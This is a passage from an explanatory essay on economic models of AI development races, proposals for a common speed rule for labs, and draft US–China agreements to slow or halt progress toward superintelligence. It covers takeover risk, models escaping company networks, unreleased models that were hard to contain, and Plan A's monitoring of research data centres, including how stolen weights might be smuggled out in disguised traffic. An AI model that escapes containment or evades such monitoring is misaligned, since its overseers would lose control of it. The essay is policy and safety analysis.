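In the worked example, a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5, and the firms discount future profits at a rate r = 3. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, a firm that races raises its own profit by about 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Profits therefore grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both pace. The firms have to decide whether the extra 5 percentage points of growth are worth the danger.

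Two firms that race from the threshold get further and further above it, so the hazard may keep rising. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, h, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. In the example h is 0.9, or 9 percent a year. For each unit of current profit, the two plans are then worth

pacing: 1 / [r − g(a − b)] = 1 / 2.5 = 0.400

racing: 1 / [r − (a − b) + h] = 1 / 2.9 ≈ 0.345

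Both firms prefer pacing, but that doesn't guarantee that they will pace. The result depends on two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is the growth that two firms give up by pacing together, (1 − g)(a − b), which is 0.5 here. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth more than pacing even to firms that could trust each other completely, and permanent pacing isn't stable.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)a, or 1.0, is the growth that a firm gives up if it slows down alone. It is higher than the lower cutoff because the rival's progress keeps reducing the firm's profit. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a permanent race isn't stable.

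Between 0.5 and 1.0, both racing and pacing are stable. The example is in this range, so the same two firms could end up doing either.

Fudenberg and Koh apply this to a firm that is slightly ahead, with a capability of 0.20 against 0.10, and exactly on the threshold. If it slows to the pace of safety work, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, or two years on the ten-year scale. Racing straight away is worth 0.3448 to the leader. Slowing down is worth about 0.370 if the rival then adopts the same pace, but only 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing. Slowing down is therefore a gamble for a leader that doesn't know how its rival will respond.

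In this model, pacing is easier to sustain when the hazard is higher or safety research is faster. If the hazard is constant above the threshold and g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 leaves pacing as the only stable choice of the two. Safety research could therefore reduce the pressure to race as well as make AI safer, but it may not remove that pressure entirely. If the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance above the threshold, fast safety research also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, where the hazard is lower, and a race can remain stable even when safety research progresses almost as fast as the firms do.

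The result also depends on how far safety lags behind at the start. AI systems that are already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. If safety is too far behind, waiting costs the leader so much that it races forever. Many people think safety is already that far behind, and for them the example is too hopeful. But the firms in the model care only about lost profits, and executives who also care about being killed should be more willing to slow down.

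### When rivals can't see each other's best models

A firm that holds back needs to know whether its rival is doing the same. But firms use new systems internally before releasing them, so rivals see each other's progress late. Fudenberg and Koh's model adds a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In the model, a capability produces no profit or danger until the firm deploys it, and the rival can't see it until then.

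Suppose both firms have agreed to pace, but one secretly starts racing. The other sees nothing unusual and keeps pacing for L units of time. By the time it notices and starts racing too, the cheat has a permanent lead of (1 − g)L. If the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing is stable only when L is short enough that this lead isn't worth the risk of disaster.

In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that allows pacing is 0.61 units, or about six years if a unit is ten years. This limit shrinks quickly as the hazard approaches the lower cutoff.

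| Constant hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | If a unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 6 years |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 10 months |
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 5 months |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 1 month |

On this scale, the two-month gap that METR estimated between internal and public models would make pacing fail only if firms were already close to indifferent between pacing and racing. The scale is invented, so this doesn't show that a two-month gap is safe. But the result does suggest that secrecy is most damaging when firms see only a modest danger, as many of them may now.

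Pacing is stable above the upper cutoff whatever the lag, and no amount of openness makes it stable below the lower one. For cases in between, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal models and report on them, which would shorten the lag without changing release dates. States face the same problem if one of them can break a treaty in secret.

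### Why a worse catastrophe might deter nobody

In the models discussed so far, people become more careful as the catastrophe gets worse or more likely. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in one kind of race the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

Two players are about to deploy AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is aligned and produces a value V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are

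first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a player compares going first with going second, it cancels out. Going first is better whenever V is above

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

and D doesn't appear in that expression at all.

In an example with invented numbers, I is $1 trillion, V is $6 trillion, D is $10 trillion and π is 50 percent. The winner takes everything, so S is 0. The first player expects to lose $3 trillion and the second expects to lose $5 trillion, so both hurry to be first. If D is $100 trillion instead, they expect to lose $48 trillion and $50 trillion. The disaster is ten times worse, but going first still reduces the expected loss by $2 trillion.

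Deploying would be worthwhile for its own sake only if V were above 12 in the first case, or 102 in the second. Tan calls the range between 2 and those values the *suicide region*, where players deploy although they expect to lose by it. The region grows as D increases. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war does deter a first strike.

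It gets worse if each player thinks its own system is safer. Going first then has a further benefit of

D × (π for its own system − π for its rival's)

which Tan calls the *saviour premium*. In Carlsmith's example the chances of survival are 50 percent if A builds first and 40 percent if B does, so the premium is a tenth of D. The people who worry most about disaster, and trust their rivals least, then have the strongest reason to hurry. If both players believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

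Tan concludes that voluntary pauses won't work, and that frightening accidents won't either unless they lead governments to change the payoffs. Cappelen and colleagues were more hopeful that a clear enough accident could produce a ban. Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make developers post a deposit that they lose if they deploy a system without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D to match the harm to both players. Tan admits this is impossible for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help. The second remedy is to share the prize. With D at 10, the loser would need to be guaranteed 45 percent of its value.

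The weakest part of Tan's model is its assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys anyway, just as dangerously. The model leaves out the option in which nobody deploys, which would be worth 0 to both players instead of −3 and −5. Tan says this omission is deliberate, because the race is already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND model covers the period before a race starts. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain.

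Even a small change to Tan's assumption makes D matter again. Suppose that when one player waits, the other feels less hurried and spends longer on safety, which raises π from 50 to 80 percent. When D is 10, the expected loss from waiting falls from 5 to 2, while the expected loss from going first is still 3, so waiting is better. When D is 100, the losses are 20 and 48, so the advantage of waiting is larger. The size of a catastrophe affects a decision only if the decision changes the catastrophe's probability, which it doesn't in Tan's basic case. A larger catastrophe speeds players up if they believe they are safer than their rivals, and slows them down if their restraint makes others more careful.

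### Four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a moratorium.

Each of two states either races or pauses. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses has no chance of causing one. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. If W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than total defeat.

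Suppose W is 1, the states are level, and both are fairly sure about what it takes to build superintelligence. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent. Under the paper's formulas, racing stops being worthwhile once C is above about 1.6 if the rival is paused, or about 8.9 if the rival is racing. The table compares this with a case where one state has a clear lead and would win 88 percent of the time if both raced or both paused.

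| World | What is stable | Level states | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race, or both pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

The Trust world is a stag hunt, and the Preemption world includes the prisoner's dilemma. In the Subversion world, the leader is frightened enough to pause and likely to win anyway, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake. A lead can therefore make a mutual pause easier or harder, depending on C. If C is 3, two evenly matched states could agree to pause, but a laggard would exploit a leader's pause to try to overtake. If C is 5, two evenly matched states might still race, but a laggard would pause if a clear leader did, even without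 trust.

A smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. If the prize, W, falls to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a pause once C is above about 0.8. Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also helps, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

Roussel and colleagues accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite statements by scientists, the summits on AI safety and a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. This is weak evidence about C, because a president can agree that AI might destroy humanity and still fear China more, and none of these sources measures which fear is greater.

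The pause in this model is also unusually attractive, because two states that both pause run no risk of catastrophe and one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence. A real moratorium would probably leave some risk, as in Carlsmith's example, and might delay the benefits for decades.

### Which assumptions decide the answer?

Most of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes will happen if one player holds back.

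| Model | If one player holds back | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Somebody else builds AI, and can't react | Not considered, since disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The rival sees it, perhaps late, and may slow down too | Encourages pacing |
| Tan | The rival deploys at once and just as dangerously | None, or more haste if players think themselves safer |
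| Roussel and colleagues | It becomes less likely to win, but can't cause a catastrophe | Encourages a moratorium |

Tan's assumption fits the last few days of a race, when two rivals have finished systems and one is about to launch, but it fits the preceding years much less well. In those years, a company that stops a training run gives its competitors time to notice. They may slow down too, or they may speed up to take its customers, and no model can predict which. But if Tan is right about the end of the race, restraint has to start well before then.

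Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find both effects in their model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms in the model divide their resources between speed and safety, and can keep racing even when building AGI has a negative expected value. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's reasoning is similar. But in the same model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly makes its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that executives who ask for regulation may be sincere, since a common rule relieves the pressure on their own firms.

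The value of winning matters almost as much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a true prisoner's dilemma because it assumes that states value relative capability over absolute safety. A state that pauses while its opponent races loses security at once, whereas the danger from misalignment comes later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They also argue that fear of an enemy gaining one is an equally good reason to cooperate, since an agreement that restrains both sides would also prevent it.

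If they are right, Tan's S is well above zero. In the example with D at 10, players rush at a value of 2 when S is 0 and at a value of 10 when S is 0.4. But leaders act on what they believe about the prize, so a false belief that the winner takes everything would produce the same race as a true one.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that the players agree about the danger. Carlsmith points out that a player who doesn't believe in alignment risk fits neither of his games. Such a player will rush no matter what others do, and wouldn't even want an agreement under which everyone slowed down. One such player can lead others to race too. Suppose the effective hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's example is 0.9, but one firm thinks it is 0.3. That firm races. The other firm knows the hazard is 0.9, but this is below the 1.0 at which slowing down alone makes sense, so it races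 too.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even people who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It also warns that a race could push officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems unacceptable. An agreed way of measuring danger might therefore be as useful as a promise to slow down.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows for a rival that would never stop. Two rational firms can respond to this possibility by stopping together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. If a firm learns of its rival's decision sooner, it can stop first more safely, but it also loses less by continuing past the agreed date to see whether the rival has really stopped.

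Better monitoring can therefore increase the risk before it reduces it. In one very dangerous example, each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is only about 8 percent. If one unit of time in the example is a year, the firms can still stop together when news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive. When it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race until disaster strikes, and when it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. The range in which they always race disappears once each firm puts the chance of a rational rival above about 12 percent, so the problem arises only where there is hardly any trust.

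Trust is harder with more players. In the first table, A had to be 65 percent confident that B would hold back. If A faced four such rivals, acting independently, and any one of them could spoil the result, A would need to be about 90 percent confident in each. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding firms also leads firms to shift resources from safety to speed. Roussel and colleagues, who consider only two states, expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. Assuming two players is reasonable for the United States and China today, but not for the companies inside them.

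People make a state's decisions, and their interests can differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American president's party faces an election every four years, which can reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run. A reader of the LessWrong post raised a more personal motive, that superintelligence might let people live almost forever. An elderly leader who believed this might prefer a 50 percent risk of extinction now to a 10 percent risk in thirty years, when he would probably be dead anyway. His citizens, and especially their children, would choose differently. The post's author replied that few people in government think about life extension yet, though the heads of AI laboratories might well.

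## How much risk would a common speed rule for laboratories remove?

Companies that build the most advanced AI have begun asking for a way to slow down together. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. They were worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help.

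On 28 July employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Willison, 2026). On the first day, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that the blogger Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

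In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an actual slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). On 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

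Critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would favour it, known as regulatory capture. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it made its June appeal. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quoted that month, suggested a test of sincerity in which the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite, which would increase its lead.

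The critics have a point, because a rule that holds everyone to the same speed also keeps the leading company ahead. But a company that was sincerely afraid would ask for the same rule, so we can't judge from its motives whether the rule would make anyone safer.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to estimate how much risk a common speed rule would remove in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper compares three competing laboratories with the same three under a common rule.

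### State hazard and step hazard

In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed, these receive 45, 50 and 5 percent respectively. The laboratory's total compute doubles every six months whatever it does.

The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Better models speed up research, so at full speed AI covers the first half of this range in about 15 months and the second half in about 3. If a laboratory halves the share of its compute that goes to research, from 50 to 25 percent, the takeoff lasts 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short because quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, and a slower laboratory owns more compute by the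 time it reaches each stage.

There are two kinds of danger along the way. *State hazard* is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. A model that already works inside a company's network might escape this month or next, even if nobody trains anything new. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. Together they give the hazard rate

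λ = (h + k × v) × exp(−S)

where h is the state hazard per month at the current level of capability, v is how fast capability is rising, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If a laboratory pauses, v falls to zero and the step hazard disappears. The state hazard remains, but it shrinks as safety researchers keep working. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later stage by exp(−1.03), or about 0.36.

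A laboratory that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level. If nobody learned anything about safety in the meantime, a slowdown in this model would only increase the risk.

### Where the 75 percent comes from

Gan's model takes as inputs a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, an 18-month takeoff and the number of laboratories. All three come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes that independent assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is and that the government cap the risk. A company could then advance quickly only if it had a good *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its systems were acceptably safe.

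The AI Futures Project gave its numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. It imagined assessors putting the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent at full speed, and at around 40 percent under the safety-case regime, with the United States still ahead of China. The 40 percent figure works out to roughly 1 percent per company per month. The AI Futures Project admits this is an enormously high limit compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

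Gan uses the 40 percent to work out how much safety knowledge a month of research produces. In the calculation, all three laboratories pause for a year at the start of the takeoff, with their compute frozen, and then continue at full speed. A 75 percent risk means a cumulative hazard of 1.386. After the pause, the cumulative hazard is

0.356 × 1.386 + 0.018 ≈ 0.511

where 0.018 is the state hazard during the pause. That gives a risk of 1 − exp(−0.511), or 40 percent. Everything that delay achieves in the model therefore depends on this one judgement, which the AI Futures Project made about a regime of assessors and risk caps, not about a pause.

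Gan assumed most of the other inputs. At full speed, half of the danger is state hazard, and three quarters of it falls in the second half of the climb, which lasts only 3 months.

### Why each laboratory hurries

The laboratories compete for a commercial prize worth half of everything they will own between them at the end of the takeoff. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the months they take to finish, the first has a chance of winning of

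exp(−0.075·T₁) / [exp(−0.075·T₁) + exp(−0.075·T₂) + exp(−0.075·T₃)]

If three laboratories are equally advanced, each has a one in three chance of winning. A one-year lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a laboratory's chance to 55 percent. A catastrophe at any of the three leaves them all with nothing.

Taking one month longer lowers a laboratory's expected payoff by 0.25 percent because money later is worth less than money now, and by another 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win. The extra month makes the laboratory's own development safer, but that is only a third of the industry's development, so the danger the laboratory faces falls by only a third as much. It will therefore wait only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard of its own development by at least three times the total loss of 2.75 percent, or about 0.083.

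Under a common rule, all three laboratories slow down together, so none falls behind the others and the full reduction in danger counts. The only loss is the 0.25 percent, so an extra month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by just 0.0025. The laboratories would therefore agree to much more delay as a group than any would choose alone.

### What the rule achieves

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
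|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delaying the finish by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

The best common rule removes about 69 percentage points of risk. It still allows substantial research, despite looking almost like a ban, because compute keeps doubling. By month 69 a laboratory has about 2,900 times as much compute as it began with, so the 0.06 percent it can use for research is nearly twice its entire starting compute. If chip production stopped growing, the same rule would last far longer.

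By Gan's formula, the rule would also more than triple the expected value of the three laboratories at the end of the takeoff, even after discounting for the extra four years, so their support for it doesn't prove that they are altruistic. It may not be the best rule for everyone else, because Gan leaves out the patients and customers who would wait longer for better AI, and everything that people outside the laboratories would lose in a catastrophe.

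The 47 percent in the table may be the most useful number for American lawmakers. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If an American rule alone can gain only 12 months, and only by limiting capability research, then almost half of the possible futures in this model still end in catastrophe. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes this objection to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so it would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei seems to expect that a domestic slowdown would be enough, and has written that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

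### Requiring more safety work

A government could require more safety research without limiting speed. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the risk in the model would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The reduction is limited because each laboratory also races harder. Once the danger is lower, an extra month of delay removes less of it, while the prize is as attractive as before. The laboratories raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, which leaves none for serving customers. Adding a common speed rule to the same safety requirement brings the risk down to 4.1 percent.

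Gan applies this to the White House Accord, whose signatories promised audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race. Its audits could still reduce the risk if they led companies to do more safety work or made that work more effective. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 66 percent, still above the 63 percent it would reach if nobody sped up. Gan doesn't estimate how well the audits would work.

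The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting speed and requiring safety work at the same time. Companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. Auditors inside each company would check the split. Telling safety research from capability research is hard, so companies would have to publish nearly all the results of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors got free.

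Under Gan's formulas, this split would lengthen the takeoff to about 33 months and cut the risk to about 12 percent. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would also advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In that case, the takeoff would last about 28 months and the risk would be about 19 percent. The delay would then be only ten months, and the risk would be much lower than the 47 percent for a speed limit alone.

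The 19 percent is probably too optimistic. Gan assumes that five times as much safety compute would make safety knowledge build up 1.6 times as fast, an effect nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project prefers safety cases to a fixed split, because a fixed split gains most of its time early in the takeoff, when the danger is lower and AI is less useful for safety research. Since it put the risk under safety cases at 40 percent, it would presumably put the risk under a fixed split higher. But it objects that safety cases depend on the judgement of assessors, whom companies might pressure and governments might use against firms they dislike.

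### Can one laboratory do it alone?

If one of the three laboratories adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent and the others remain free to choose, the risk falls by 18 percentage points, to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone. The other two laboratories cut their research shares from 50 to 35 percent in response, but most of the improvement comes directly from the restrained laboratory, since the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if the others didn't react. This partly supports the argument Anthropic made when it loosened its promise to stop, but 18 percentage points is a large reduction for one company to achieve.

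Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold, since each would gain by speeding up again. This may be too pessimistic, because the laboratories in the model choose one research share for the whole takeoff and so can't punish a rival who breaks the pledge. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other, the threat of a future race could give both a reason to hold back now.

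A voluntary agreement might also be illegal. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. Gan argues that the law should treat rules on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless.

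### Publishing everything

In one version of the model, the laboratories slow to the pace the common rule would set, even though nothing limits their speed. Each publishes its capability findings at once, and all of them work from the same frontier. Nobody can get ahead, which removes the reward for hurrying. Each laboratory also faces all the danger that its own research adds, because that research moves everyone forward.

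Howard's suggestion works similarly, since it would stop the leader from using its best model to extend its lead. But Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, and thinks it should be as open as possible.

In practice, publication would fall well short of this ideal. A laboratory that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and one that kept its best ideas private could still race. Foreign rivals would also read the findings, a possibility Gan leaves out, and so would criminals. If misaligned AI were the only risk, complete openness might help by slowing the race, but it would be dangerous for a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities.

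### More competitors

In Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two laboratories instead of three, and 81 percent with four or five. When there are four or five, they spend all the compute they can on capability research. These figures assume that extra laboratories add danger only by making everyone hurry. If each also brings its own danger, the total still rises with each added laboratory, from one to five.

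In Gan's model, each new laboratory has its own compute. The shift from safety to speed that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found also happens when more firms divide a fixed total of industry resources. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Firms race at an expected loss only when their number exceeds a critical value.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms, regulating their resources, helping them make binding commitments or adding a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. Mergers are the most likely to please incumbents, but they would also leave fewer people in charge of a very powerful technology. A binding rule on several firms therefore seems preferable if governments can enforce one.

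### What if the danger is smaller?

Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the 2022 estimate by the group Samotsvety Forecasting for an AI takeover by 2100. The common rule then sets the research share at 0.72 percent, which under Gan's formula means a takeoff of about 48 months, and lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. Here 30 months of delay remove 21 percentage points of risk, whereas 51 months removed 69 in the original case. The delay might still be well worth it, but the case for it is weaker.

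The best alternative to a speed rule also depends on the level of danger. At 75 percent, making the prize independent of speed lowers the risk to 12 percent, while making each laboratory take into account all the danger its research adds for the industry lowers it only to 33 percent. At 25 percent, making laboratories account for this danger slows them more than changing the prize does. Making companies liable for the danger they impose on each other would therefore do relatively more good if the danger is moderate.

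Gan can't fit the model if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories choose to spend half their compute on capability research. If the risk is very small, they would spend more than half even without a prize, because the losses from delay would exceed the benefits. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, which is below the 12 percent limit. These estimates aren't strictly comparable with the limit, since they aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff. But someone who believes the risk is 5 percent even at full speed can't use this model to explain the race.

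The fit also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, if a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger is state hazard. With a shorter takeoff, the same danger is concentrated in fewer months, so a laboratory avoids more of it by hurrying. If the contest keeps its original strength and a full-speed takeoff takes 9 months, the laboratories put 95 percent of their compute into capability research and finish in 7 months, with a 77 percent risk. A common rule would stretch the takeoff to 63 months and lower the risk to 9.8 percent.

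All these totals include only the risk up to the end of the takeoff. Gan assumes that the danger then ends, for example because an AI that surpasses human experts and is still under control can help align its successors. If it can't, the common rule's 5.8 percent leaves out the risk that remains after the takeoff.

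## What would an agreement between states contain, and how far have states got?

A long American slowdown would probably require an agreement with China. Without one, the AI Futures Project expects China to catch up in about a year. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, think it would take only about six months. Both groups have worked out what an agreement between states might contain.

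MIRI's draft treaty, set out by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

The AI Futures Project published its version, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. It has six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Plan A* is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and then keep developing AI under shared limits. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project offers the story as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own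 interests.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; needs approval above 10²² | Allowed in inspected data centres, up to a capability limit that both countries raise together |
| Research on better algorithms | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Allowed, but open to the public; states can ban dangerous kinds |
| Using existing models | Allowed on monitored chips | Allowed, with stricter rules for riskier uses |
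| Who decides | A council that starts with the United States and China | Each state regulates its own companies, and states bargain over the shared limits |
| When it ends | When experts agree that alignment methods work, among other conditions | When AI systems at the level of top human experts have proved to be aligned |

### MIRI's halt

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses (FLOP). It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unregulated. These limits are low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, used about four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be worse than setting it too low.

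The draft would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an NVIDIA AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they run at half that speed in practice, 16 chips would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴.

A limit on computing power would not last long by itself, because better algorithms make training cheaper. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take

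10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

after t years. That drops below 10²² after a little more than four years, and from then on anyone could train the model without asking. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of about 7 on its own.

For this reason the draft bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it's feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

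People could keep using current AI systems, develop specialised ones such as self-driving cars, and train medium-sized models with methods on an approved list.

The draft agreement lets people keep using current AI systems, which was safer in 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote it. They warned that governments should halt AI development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, an agreement would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more intrusive inspections. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have since described unreleased models that their companies struggled to contain. If those accounts are right, states that signed the draft now would also need rules on which existing models people may run.

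The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift it once researchers have spent years solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

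The first of these conditions may be hard to meet. The agreement bans stronger models, so researchers would have to build their record on fairly weak ones, and success with those might provide little evidence about superintelligence.

### Plan A's supervised development

In Plan A, both countries declare where their chips are and stop large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. When research resumes, nearly all AI chips are in licensed data centres that both countries inspect. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains that companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, but no model may exceed a capability limit, which the two countries raise at the same time and by the same amount.

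*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement by the AI Futures Project, divides data centres into two kinds. *Inference data centres* serve customers and may run only approved models. *Research data centres* train new models and run experiments, so they are much more dangerous, and inspectors watch them much more closely. Research centres can send data to the public at only about one megabyte a second, which makes a model's weights hard to steal.

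Alexander says that copying the weights out would take decades at the permitted speed, but that depends on inspection as well as the speed limit. If nobody looked at the traffic, a thief could copy out a five-terabyte model in about two months. Because the research centre posts a copy of all this traffic online, the thief would have to disguise the weights as something else. If one percent of the traffic could carry hidden data, the theft would take about 16 years.

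The supplement's most unusual rule is *total research transparency*, under which companies let the public see their code, their experiments and their models' written reasoning. Anyone can buy computing time in a research centre and study the newest models. The models' weights stay secret, because a hidden project could use them to advance quickly and criminals could remove the safeguards.

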